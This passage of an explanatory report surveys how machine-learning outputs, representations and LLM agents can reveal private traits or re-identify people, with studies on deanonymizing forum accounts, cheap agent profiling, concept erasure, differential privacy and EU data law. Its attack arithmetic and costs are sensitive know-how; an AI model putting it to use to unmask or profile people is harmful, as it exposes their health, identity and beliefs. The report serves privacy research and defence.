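Abascal and colleagues studied a similar case, in which many users jointly train an encoder for tagging photos and each user's collection counts as a separate group. An attacker who had other photos of a person, none of them used in training, could often tell whether that person's collection had been included. In a medical example from Hartmann and colleagues, someone who knows a person's approximate weight and blood pressure, but has none of their records, might work out that the person's measurements are in a database of cancer patients.

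Facts about large groups can be sensitive too. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats many people with HIV and keeps this quiet to protect them from stigma. Suppose a model reveals that 30% of a clinic's patients have HIV. Anyone who sees a neighbour go in then has reason to think there is a 30% chance that the neighbour has it. Domingo-Ferrer would not count this as disclosure, which in that paper means learning a person's confidential trait "with great precision", though the neighbour might. However, the model reveals something new only if the share was secret, since the name of a specialist HIV clinic already gives away as much.

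Businesses have a different reason to object, because a model can leak their trade secrets without harming their customers. A customer-service model might reveal that a company's customers mostly have low incomes, and a shop's recommendation system might show a competitor which products sell best. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls the attack "confidential property inference". This doesn't contradict Domingo-Ferrer, who accepts that such a leak may embarrass the model's producer.

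## How do separate inferences combine into a profile or an identity?

In the HIV clinic example, the group statistic supported a guess about one neighbour only when someone also saw the neighbour enter the clinic. People who combine evidence this way may want to build a profile, which lists the probable traits of someone they can already single out, or to learn a person's identity, which is called re-identification. Many weak guesses can add up to a revealing profile, but finding a name usually requires a few precise facts.

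### Adding up weak scores

Suppose 2% of people have some trait, and an attacker has five scores for one person, each from a different narrow model. On every model, a high score is three times as common among people with the trait as among people without it. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds, the number of people with the trait for each person without it. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and each high score multiplies them by three. After five high scores,

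odds = (1/49) × 3⁵ = 243/49 ≈ 5,

which corresponds to a probability of 83%. After one high score the probability is only 6%, and after three it is 36%.

Few people with the trait would get five high scores, though. Suppose each model gives a high score to 60% of people with the trait and 20% of everyone else. In a population of a million, about 1,560 of the 20,000 people with the trait would get five high scores, along with about 310 people without it. The attacker's list would be 83% correct but would leave out 92% of the people with the trait.

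The multiplication also assumes that the scores are independent, both among people with the trait and among people without it. Within each group, a high score on one model must not make a high score on the next more likely. Narrow models often break this assumption because they share inputs such as age and postcode. If all five scores followed age alone, the last four would repeat the first, and the probability would stay at 6%. With partial overlap, each score after the first might multiply the odds by only 1.5, which would bring the probability to 24%, while an attacker who multiplied by three each time would calculate 83%.

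### Narrowing down to one person

Researchers often use bits to measure progress towards identifying someone. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one person in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

A reliable record of someone's sex gives about one bit. A guess gives less, because the attacker can't safely rule out the candidates who don't fit it. For a trait that half of people have, a guess that is right with probability *p* gives on average

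1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

| What the attacker has | Bits |
|---|---|
| Exact birth date | 14.8 |
| Birth year | 6.3 |
| Sex, from a reliable record | 1.0 |
| Balanced yes-or-no trait, guessed with 90% accuracy | 0.53 |
| Balanced yes-or-no trait, guessed with 70% accuracy | 0.12 |

An attacker would need about 38 independent guesses at 90% accuracy to gain 20 bits of information. An exact birth date alone provides most of that information. Eighty years contain about 29,200 dates, so about 34 people in a million share any one of them.

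The number of inferences needed to identify a particular person can be far from the average. A reliable record that someone has a condition affecting one person in 1,000 gives about 10 bits of identifying information, but knowing that someone doesn't have it rules out almost nobody.

### From the governor's records to Facebook Likes

In 1997, the researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts using his ZIP code, sex and date of birth. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) calls this exact matching. Sweeney later estimated that these three facts single out 87% of the US population, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure. The estimate is plausible because birth date and sex have about 58,000 possible combinations.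 If a ZIP code had 10,000 residents spread evenly across them, about 84% would have a combination that no other resident shared.

Later researchers used longer lists of smaller facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released to public profiles on IMDb, using a handful of each person's preferences. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films, which narrow the search more than popular ones. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. To identify the person behind one of those records, an attacker would still need to know four places where that person had been, and when.

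Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) condensed 55,000 possible Facebook Likes into 100 underlying patterns, then used the patterns to predict users' characteristics. A single Like reveals little about a person, but the Likes of thousands of users show which pages tend to be liked together.

Predictions of this kind are useful for advertising but quite imprecise. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of at most 0.43 between their incomes and predictions from their Likes and status updates, so the predictions accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in income. For predictions of the five main personality traits, a meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.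 If the traits are independent and follow bell curves, predictions of all five would together provide only about half a bit of identifying information.

### Why small tests mislead

It is much easier to pick a person out of a hundred candidates than out of a million. Rocher and colleagues studied how quickly success falls as the number of candidates grows. They measured correctness, the share of people an attacker identifies correctly. If four people share all the facts the attacker knows, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. Averaged over everyone, correctness therefore has a simple form:

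correctness = number of distinguishable groups / number of people.

As a population grows, more of the newcomers share a combination of facts with someone already in it, so identifications are correct less often. How quickly this happens depends on how many people have common combinations and how many have rare ones.

How many people a set of facts can identify depends on both how much information the facts carry and how the population is spread across combinations of them. A popular rule holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is larger than the world's population, but this assumes that all combinations are equally common. Rocher and colleagues added a second number for how heavily the population is spread over rare combinations. In their model, facts that carry 40 bits on average could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on that second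 number.

Their model can also use small tests to forecast how often a technique will be correct in a larger population. A technique that is right for 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000 would be right for about 21% among 10,000. The team checked these forecasts against 476 measured curves. When the small test covered a tenth of the final population, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods, such as those that recognise faces or writing styles.

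The forecasts differ greatly between techniques. Recognising authors by their writing style becomes much less reliable beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates, while one face-recognition system would correctly identify 62% of the world's population from a single photo. The second forecast extrapolates far from its test data, which had a million faces, about 0.01% of the population. Even with samples of 0.1%, forecasts for machine-learning methods were typically off by 23 points. *Expanding the attack surface* reports that accuracy also falls only slowly as datasets of locations and grocery purchases grow.

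The brain-scan matching rates came from small collections, so they can't be applied directly to a large hospital archive.

### Identifying people from what they write

The older methods mostly needed data in tables, such as ratings or locations. General-purpose language models can extract the same kinds of facts from ordinary writing and search the web for a matching person. The systems in the studies below worked from posts, interviews, photos and public web pages, not from the output of narrow models, which is often much less precise.

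In their main test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. The owners had publicly linked their two accounts, so the team knew the right answers, and it removed names and links from the accounts before the test. Their system could decline to answer when it was unsure. At 90% precision, it found about 55% of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. With only 1,000 candidates, the system found 68%.

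Recall was far lower when there was less evidence. The team split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts, one for a general community and one for smaller communities, and tried to match them using only opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The team also gave AI agents summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts, with identifying details removed, and let them search the web. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per account. The most realistic test used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agents proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists tested, and the team judged nine correct but could not fully verify them.

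Most of these accounts belonged to people who had chosen to link them to their real names and had probably been less careful about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may therefore be lower for people trying to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of false matches to change less for this group, because a cautious system can decline to answer when it finds little evidence.

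That rate is especially important when the person may not be among the candidates at all. In the main tests, every person had a match to find. In general,

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*W*),

where *π* is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, *T* is the share the system matches correctly and *F* the share it matches to someone else. *W* is the share of people without a match for whom it proposes one anyway. When *π* is tiny, even a very small *W* produces more false matches than true ones.

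Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system would keep 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the system could wrongly propose matches for no more than about one in a million of the people who have none. They tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the system had made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could plausibly be 6 in 10,000. At that rate, about 98% of its proposed matches would be wrong.

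Their forecasts for larger populations are also uncertain. They estimate about 45% recall among a million Hacker News candidates by extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Rocher and colleagues found that such simple curves can greatly overestimate or underestimate success.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) used synthetic interviews based on real people and found that models anyone can download also performed strongly. A company that blocks such requests on its own service therefore can't prevent them elsewhere. The study also concludes that removing names is not enough, because combinations of other facts can identify a person.

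### A test on real search records

Search histories can identify people even after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 pseudonymous users, and journalists identified one woman from her searches. Twenty years later, the European Commission ordered Google's parent company to share search data with competitors and specified how to anonymise it. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tried to find real people in a sample of that data.

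The team chose 98,501 people who had taken part in public events, such as conferences and sports competitions, and built profiles of them from public sources with some help from AI. They then looked for each person's searches, and Google checked the suspected matches. The team found confirmed matches for 0.094% of the people, or about 93. Each confirmed match took an average of three hours of work, equivalent to €105, which the team considered too little to deter an attacker.

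This success rate is hundreds of times lower than those in the Hacker News tests, but the results are not directly comparable. Some of the people may have had no searches in the sample, and the Commission's measures had already removed much of the identifying detail. The team's ethics committee also restricted what the team could try. The rate was below 0.47%, the limit the team had set in advance for an insignificant risk, although one region exceeded it. That limit depends on assumptions about how many attackers would try and how well other safeguards would work. European law considers how likely someone is to use a given means of identification, so real-world tests of this kind are also relevant to law.

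### Profiles from phones and public pages

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that sent data from people's phones to language models. The 465 participants, all in the US, shared their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. The models made five inferences about each person, on subjects such as health, money and religion.

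Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 31% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. A third of the errors were about income, sometimes because the models assumed that someone living in a rich area must be rich. Other errors applied a true fact to the wrong person or the wrong time. For example, the models inferred a connection to a horse from one participant's photos, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter.

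Some conclusions also relied on the same evidence. In one example, the models used a person's neighbourhood to infer both liberal politics and a possible connection to the LGBTQ+ community. Someone who treated these as two independent clues to a third trait would count the neighbourhood twice.

The study has no baseline, such as participants' ratings of inferences drawn from another person's phone. A statement such as "You are a homeowner with a moderate to high income" may be true of many people, and the system chose which inferences to show partly by how accurate they seemed. The researchers compare their results with a 24.4% accuracy rate for commercial data brokers, but that figure is for guesses about gender and age group, a different task. However, their app used open models from 2024 and only a small part of each phone's data, so a company with newer models and full access could probably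 do better.

Few of the inferences contained direct identifiers. About 2.3% included the name of the participant, a friend or a relative, and 1.9% included an exact address. The models found these in the phone's data, so they did not have to infer anyone's identity.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent with human experts. Both searched for public information about 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, starting with their names and workplaces. The experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct. The agent's most accurate version found 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, of which 93% were correct and about seven were false. Another version found 70 facts per person in five minutes with 92% accuracy, but refused to profile 30% of the people.

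The agent cost less than $3 per person. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case because academics publish much more about themselves than most people do. The experts might have found more if they had spent longer.

Other studies report even lower costs. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates that its system profiles an anonymous account in about 30 seconds, at a fiftieth of the cost of an hour of human work. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) reports a cost of 14 to 18 cents per person for 14 participants. These figures don't include the cost of checking the results, which matters if an attacker needs to know which parts of a profile are true.

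### What a narrow model could add

None of these experiments measured how much more an attacker would learn by also using a narrow model's output. Judging by the arithmetic, a label or an inferred trait would usually add very little to a search for someone's name. The disease score in the earlier example of heavy drinkers gives, on average, only 0.08 bits of information about whether a patient drinks heavily. By contrast, when a scientist describes a published project in an interview, only a few authors may fit the description.

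Guesses are most useful near the end of a search for someone's identity. Once a birth date has reduced a million candidates to 34, a good guess at the person's sex roughly halves the list, at the risk of discarding the right person. The same guess would do little for an attacker who still had a million names to check, because about 500,000 would remain.

An attacker can use an exact score to link records without understanding what the score means. A score with four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values and could carry up to 13 bits of information, almost as many as a birth date. If a named file and an anonymous one contain the same person's score from the same model and input, the attacker can look for the matching number. Rounding the score to one decimal place would leave at most about 3.5 bits. The attack fails if the model has rescored the person on new data and the number has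 changed. A representation contains many such numbers and, as with the brain scans, may remain similar even when the input changes.

Narrow outputs probably matter more for building profiles than for identifying people, because a profiling attacker already knows whom the outputs concern. In the closest experiment, researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, used language models to infer the traits of 891 Facebook users from more than 435,000 ads the users had seen. The models did as well as people, and sometimes better, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. Facebook uses predictions about its users to decide which ads to show them, so each ad weakly reflects those predictions. But advertisers also choose their audiences, and the experiment doesn't separate the two influences.

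General-purpose AI makes it easier to collect such traces and interpret them together, but it can't make overlapping evidence independent. A credit score, an insurance price and an advert may all reflect the same income and address. An attacker who already knows both would learn little from any of them. An attacker learns more from a score based on a record they can't see, like the hospital's risk score sent to an employer.

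## Can the extra information be removed while keeping the intended prediction?

Developers can often hide one specific trait without losing much accuracy, but Stadler and colleagues proved in 2024 that hiding everything except the intended prediction is usually impossible.

### The least-privilege theorem

Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. Several research teams suggested applying this principle to representations, so that a phone could send a server only the information needed for one task. Stadler and colleagues were the first to define this goal formally.

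Their definition takes as its baseline the information that can't be hidden if the prediction is to be made, which they call fundamental leakage. For example, a patient who wants a diagnosis has to let the service learn the diagnosis, and therefore anything the diagnosis suggests about her age or sex. A representation breaks the principle only if it reveals more than the true label does.

Let *X* be the input, *Y* its true label, *Z* the representation and *S* any other attribute. Two quantities matter:

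utility = log₂ (Pr[guess *Y* correctly from *Z*] / Pr[guess *Y* correctly without *Z*])

inference gain = log₂ (Pr[guess *S* correctly from *Z* and *Y*] / Pr[guess *S* correctly from *Y* alone])

Both measures assume the best possible guesser. If a representation raises accuracy on an evenly split label from 50% to 90%, its utility is log₂(0.90/0.50), or about 0.85. If it raises accuracy on some trait from 60% to 75% for someone who already knows the label, the gain is log₂(0.75/0.60), or about 0.32.

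The theorem applies when labels are uncertain, meaning that every input has some chance, however small, of receiving each label. Then, for any number γ, no representation can have both

utility > γ, and inference gain ≤ γ for every attribute *S*.

In other words, a representation that is useful for its task must help at least as much with guessing some other attribute.

The proof considers the largest gain that a representation could give on any attribute, for someone who doesn't know the label:

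largest gain = log₂ Σ max Pr(*z* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all possible representations *z*, and the maximum is over all inputs *x*. The representation can't help with guessing the label by more than this amount, so the utility is at most the largest gain. Knowing the label would reduce the largest gain only if it ruled out some inputs. Uncertain labels rule out none, so the largest gain stays the same, and some attribute must achieve it.

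### What the theorem leaves possible

The attribute the theorem guarantees may be meaningless. Suppose half of all chest X-rays show a cloudy patch. Radiologists diagnose pneumonia in 90% of the patients with a patch and 10% of the others. The representation is a single digit that shows whether there is a patch. With it, a classifier can get the diagnosis right 90% of the time instead of 50%, so its utility is 0.85.

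We can invent an attribute with a larger gain. Patients whose X-ray and diagnosis agree (a patch and pneumonia, or neither) get a random number from 1 to 9, and everyone else gets the number 10. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess a patient's number correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also has the representation can tell whether the X-ray and diagnosis agree, so they can guess correctly 20% of the time. The gain is log₂ 2, or 1, which is more than the utility, as the theorem requires, but no patient would mind if a stranger guessed this number.

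The gain is much smaller, only 0.15, for the one real feature in the example. The diagnosis alone is enough to tell whether there is a patch with 90% accuracy, and the representation raises this to 100%. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that a useful representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that such a representation must reveal race or sex.

The representation in this example also contains no more information than the model's yes-or-no prediction. A hospital that released only that prediction would still break the principle, because the prediction reveals something about the X-ray that the radiologist's diagnosis does not.

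Perfect protection is possible when the label is a fixed function of the input, because the phone can then compute the label and send only that. A model's prediction is normally a fixed function of the X-ray, so a system can send the prediction and reveal nothing else. This is perfect protection if the patient agreed to reveal what the model predicts, but it may not be if the patient agreed to reveal what a radiologist would conclude.

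The theorem also covers all attributes at once, so it sets no limit on how well a developer can hide any particular one. Stadler and colleagues suggest that considering only attributes an attacker could efficiently identify might allow a better trade-off. This guarantee would be weaker than the original one, but it might still cover everything patients care about.

### Twelve face attributes

Stadler and colleagues also tested real attributes, using 13,143 photos of faces with labels such as "smiling", "attractive", "male" and "pale skin". They trained a network to predict each of 12 attributes in turn. An attacker with a fifth of the photos then tried to infer the other attributes, first from the predicted attribute's true label alone and then from that label and the network's last layer.

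Even the "attractive" label made a person's sex slightly easier to guess, because it had a correlation of −0.31 with "male". Someone who asks a service to rate their looks might not expect that.

For every task, the representations gave the attacker a gain on at least one other attribute that was larger than the network's utility. A network trained to detect smiles helped to reveal whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender. These are real personal attributes, whereas the theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, possibly one as artificial as the random numbers.

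However, comparing gain with utility can be misleading because both depend on how common each answer is. If 90% of people share a label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of only 0.15, while the gain on an evenly split trait can be as high as 1. The gain for some attributes may have exceeded the utility mainly because the task left little room for improvement.

The team then retrained each network to hide the attribute it had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but the attacker's gain on some other attribute still exceeded the utility, and hiding one attribute could make another leak more. Stadler and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. They found the same general pattern in lower layers of the network, in a larger network and in a model trained on hospital records. With another method of hiding attributes, applied to a model that predicts income from census data, the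 gain exceeded the utility for two of the four attributes tested.

These results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who is worried about one trait, because the method reduced the leak it targeted. But a developer who hides race should also check whether the new representation reveals more about age or sex.

### Adversarial censoring

Gradient reversal, which Stadler and colleagues used on the faces, is a form of the adversarial censoring that Song and Shmatikov tried. An opposing network is trained to predict the trait, and its training signal reaches the encoder with the sign flipped. The encoder therefore changes in ways that make the trait harder to predict.

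The developer must decide how much weight to give hiding the trait relative to the intended task. According to *RESFL* (2025), which uses adversarial censoring when many devices train a model together, a larger weight leaves less information about the trait in the representation but may make the model worse at its task. Its analysis gives an upper limit on what the representation reveals about the chosen trait, which differs from differential privacy's protection of training records.

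Removing information about a private trait lowers the accuracy of the intended prediction more when the two are closely related. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports tests on photos of celebrities in which accuracy fell significantly for attributes strongly correlated with the private ones, but remained high for attributes such as gestures, which had little connection to them. In Song and Shmatikov's tests, adversarial censoring reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 25 percentage points.

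In practice, adversarial training shows only that one network failed to find the trait. The encoder might have learned to exploit a weakness of that network, and a different network might still find the trait. The method also can't protect a trait that nobody recorded.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes a trait from a model's representations without retraining the model. The best-known method, *LEACE* (2023), provably prevents any linear classifier from detecting the trait. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

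The proof depends on a condition called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can use a representation to predict a trait better than a rule that ignores the representation. This holds if and only if the average representation is the same in every group, for example among men and women. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, every linear classifier gives them the same average score, so none can predict sex with a lower expected error than the rule that ignores the representation, on any of the usual measures of error used in training.

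LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and then reverses the rescaling:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*),

where *m* is the average representation, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it, and *P* picks out the part to remove. For a yes-or-no trait, this removes a single direction from a representation that may have hundreds. Among methods of this mathematical form that meet the condition, LEACE changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance.

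Some classifiers can still detect a trait when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose one number in a representation is always 0 for women, while for men it is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier can't reliably tell them apart using this number. A classifier that checks whether the number is 0 is always right.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photos from four general-purpose image models and tested 85 pairs of a task and a trait to hide. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the proof guarantees. On new photos, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55 on average, depending on the image model, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

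Another test of LEACE used about 19,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The intended task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. LEACE reduced the best attack's AUROC for detecting the tube from 0.93 to 0.80, but it also reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73.

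This loss occurred because about 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Much of the difference between the two groups' averages therefore came from the collapsed lung itself, and LEACE removed that difference. A small neural network lost only 0.02 because it could use information that LEACE had left in place. He and colleagues instead propose erasing only the differences among patients with the same diagnosis, which brought the linear classifier back up to 0.87.

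LEACE is best suited to cases where only a linear classifier will use the representation, such as a fixed final layer that should not use a trait. It offers weak protection when a hospital gives representations to someone else, who can train any classifier on them, including a non-linear one. Newer non-linear methods, such as the one that removed gender from job biographies, may do better, but that result is also limited to the probes tested.

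### Differential privacy

Differential privacy in training mainly protects the people whose records trained the model, and even for them, strong protection has often reduced accuracy. Jayaraman and Evans reported in 2019 that simple yes-or-no classifiers could be accurate with an ε of 1 or less, but that complex models needed much larger values, which weaken the guarantee; one early neural network used an ε of 369,200. They concluded that complex models were useless under strong guarantees and stayed accurate only when the guarantees were essentially meaningless. Still, known attacks revealed much less than the weak guarantees allowed.

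*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) tested differentially private training on models of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. The attacker tried to infer the strength of brain waves at different frequencies from the encoder's representation. This test shows what information survives, although brain-wave strength isn't a personal trait like race. Training the final classifier with an ε of 4 or 8 made essentially no difference to the attack, unsurprisingly, since the encoder stayed the same.

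Developers can also add noise to the representations before releasing them. In Tai's tests, this made it harder to match recordings from the same person, but the strength of the brain waves remained partly readable even with a lot of noise. Shortening the representations or randomly deleting some of their numbers didn't solve the problem either. The test datasets contained only 10 to 23 people each, so the exact size of the leaks is uncertain.

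A simplified calculation in the same paper suggests why noise is not very effective. If σ² is the amount of noise and α the strength of the information in the representation, the attacker's estimates have a correlation with the truth of

1 / √(1 + σ²/α).

With as much noise as information, this correlation is still 0.71.

Noise gives a formal guarantee only if there is enough of it to make all inputs look similar, which is the aim of local differential privacy. It requires that, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′* and every representation *z*,

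Pr[*x* produces *z*] ≤ 2^ε × Pr[*x′* produces *z*].

Unlike differential privacy in training, this protects a new patient, and it covers every attribute, including those nobody has thought of. But it makes individual predictions much less accurate. In the example of the cloudy patch, an ε of 1 means that the phone can report truthfully only two thirds of the time whether there is a patch, which lowers diagnostic accuracy from 90% to 63%. Noise like this works better in surveys, where the errors largely cancel out across thousands of people.

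Stadler and colleagues prove that local differential privacy limits the gain on every attribute to ε. They conclude that least-privilege learning can't preserve more utility than local differential privacy, as some researchers had hoped. But they prove only that the same upper limit on utility applies to both, and the utility actually achieved can differ. In the same example, the noise-free representation has a largest gain of 1 and allows 90% accuracy, compared with 63% under local differential privacy with an ε of 1. It is more accurate because limiting the average gain is a weaker requirement than making every pair of inputs look similar.

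### Coarser outputs

Rounding the confidence score or returning only the label is a simple way to reduce what an output reveals. The formula for the largest gain implies that an output with *k* possible values can multiply an observer's chance of correctly guessing any trait by at most *k*. A yes-or-no label can therefore at most double that chance, while a score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and could multiply it by up to 101. These limits apply to a single output, but an observer who sees the results of several models can combine them.

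A limit that lets an observer's chance of guessing a trait double may still allow far too much. If the observer could already guess correctly 45% of the time, the limit would allow 90%. Rounding scores may not prevent such inferences either, since Mehnaz and colleagues' second attack could infer some traits using only labels. Rounding is more useful against linkage by exact scores.

For some models, rounding the outputs may also have little benefit because they reveal little extra information to begin with. In one set of tests by Jayaraman and Evans, attacks that used a model's outputs did about as well as imputation alone.

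Returning only a label makes the model less useful to people who need the detail. A doctor with 50 positive results can't tell which patients to see first if the model returns only "pneumonia" for each. A hospital could show the full score to the doctor and only the label to the insurer, since they need the result for different purposes.

### Robust Privacy

*Robust Privacy* proposes a way to make a label less revealing without retraining the model. The system makes many copies of a person's data, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. If nearly all the noisy copies get the same label, a small change in the original data can't alter the label returned.

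For a model with two possible answers, the guarantee covers all inputs within a distance

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the amount of noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If *p* is 99%, *R* is 2.3 times σ, but for a close call with a *p* of 60%, it is only 0.25 times σ. Someone who sees the answer can't tell which input within this distance produced it, apart from a small chance that the estimate of *p* was wrong. A yes-or-no trait is protected only if switching it moves the input by less than *R*.

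The main test used 100,000 insurance records and a model that predicts whether someone is at high risk. The attacker saw only the model's label and knew everything about the person except their age. For people labeled high-risk, the attacker searched for the youngest age that would still produce that label. This narrowed the person's age to a typical range of 23.5 years, ending at a fixed upper limit of 60. With the strongest protection, the range grew to 30 years.

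That modest improvement came with a large drop in accuracy, from 100% to 84%. Answering "not high risk" for everyone would have been 63% accurate. The results may understate the benefit, because the search had a fixed upper limit that excluded any possible ages above 60. The original model's perfect accuracy also suggests the label followed an almost exact rule, which would make it unusually revealing.

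Each protected prediction required 5,000 runs of the model. With 1,000 runs, the predictions were less accurate and the range of possible ages was narrower. An organisation can therefore improve both accuracy and privacy, up to a point, by running the model more times.

The method did much better against an attack that uses many queries to reconstruct a typical photo of someone in a face-recognition model's training data. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, while the model remained 98.4% accurate. Training with differential privacy gave similar protection only when accuracy fell to about 62%, and even then ε was in the millions. This attack relies on small changes in the input changing the model's answer, which the added noise prevents.

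The paper also reports that an attacker can still use many queries to train an imitation of the model, because the protected answers reveal its general behaviour. The method also can't hide what people can infer from the answer itself, such as that someone at high risk is probably older.

### Keeping representations and weights private

The most reliable way to prevent someone from probing a representation is to withhold it. When a recipient might use non-linear classifiers, He and colleagues recommend access restrictions and data use agreements, unless the owner has an erasure method that works against such classifiers. An agreement doesn't remove any information, so it depends on the recipient's honesty and the owner's ability to detect misuse.

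Some developers instead rely on compressing data so heavily that nobody can reconstruct the original. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* warns that such a representation may still reveal a trait correlated with the intended task. An owner can make it harder to train a probe by removing identifiers, timestamps and the original order of the records, any of which might link a representation to a person whose trait is known. This doesn't help if the attacker can run the encoder on other people's data.

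If a phone doesn't send the server a representation of a photo, it must either send the photo itself, which reveals even more, or run the whole model. Running the model on the phone protects the user best, because only the prediction needs to leave the device. But it gives the weights to everyone who installs the app, which exposes the people in the training data to membership and property inference.

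A hospital that runs its own model on its own patients already holds the X-rays, so it can more easily keep the weights and representations on its own computers and send out only predictions. Judging by Jayaraman and Evans's hospital test, this could prevent much of the leak when an attacker has few labelled records.

### Choosing a defence

The right defence depends on which part of the system other people can see.

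| What others can see | Suitable defence | What they might still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Robust Privacy, if a precise measurement such as age is sensitive | Anything the label itself suggests |
| Confidence score | Rounding, or returning only the label | Traits correlated with the label |
| Representation | Sending only the prediction; otherwise erasing named traits and testing with non-linear probes | Traits that nobody named, or that a stronger probe could find |
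| Weights | Running the model on the owner's computers; otherwise differential privacy in training | General patterns, and group statistics unless the owner re-samples the data |

Representations shared for research are the hardest to protect, because researchers often want them for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. Keeping only the information needed for one prediction would make them useless for those tasks, and a later study may need any trait the owner erases. The owner can still remove a few traits that no planned study requires, but must rely mainly on controlling who gets the data and what they may do with it.

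## Does the law protect an attribute that was inferred rather than disclosed?

When an owner can't remove a trait from a model or its representations, people have to rely on the law to limit who may infer that trait and how they may use it. In the European Union, an inference about an identifiable person usually counts as personal data. Since 2022 the EU's highest court has also extended special protection to ordinary data that someone could use to deduce a sensitive trait. US protection varies by state and more often depends on whether a company meant to make the inference.

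### Inferences as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information that the person did not supply and information that is false. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments about a person count, not only facts. A model's guess that a named patient drinks heavily would presumably count for the same reason.

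The CJEU interpreted personal data more narrowly in an earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analyses that officials had written of their applications. The court held that the facts about applicants in those documents were personal data but that the legal analysis itself was not. A company might use this ruling to argue that it must disclose its conclusion about a customer but not the reasoning behind it.

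People can ask for a copy of their personal data and have errors corrected, but these rights work less well for inferences. A probability is hard to correct, because if a model gives a patient who never drinks a 43% chance of being a heavy drinker, it may still be true that 43% of patients with her score are heavy drinkers. The right to take one's data to another company covers only data that the person provided, and 2017 guidance from EU regulators excludes inferred data.

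A statistic about a training group, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have HIV, usually isn't personal data under the GDPR because it doesn't concern an identifiable person. The GDPR therefore offers little protection against property inference, which extracts such statistics from a model. Lawyers also dispute whether a trained model, or a representation with no name attached, is anonymous. That question is separate from the legal status of an inference about a known person.

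### Three rulings on indirect revelation

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from collecting, storing or using special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Special category data includes data on health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU has ruled three times since 2022 on whether the ban covers ordinary facts that reveal one of these traits indirectly.

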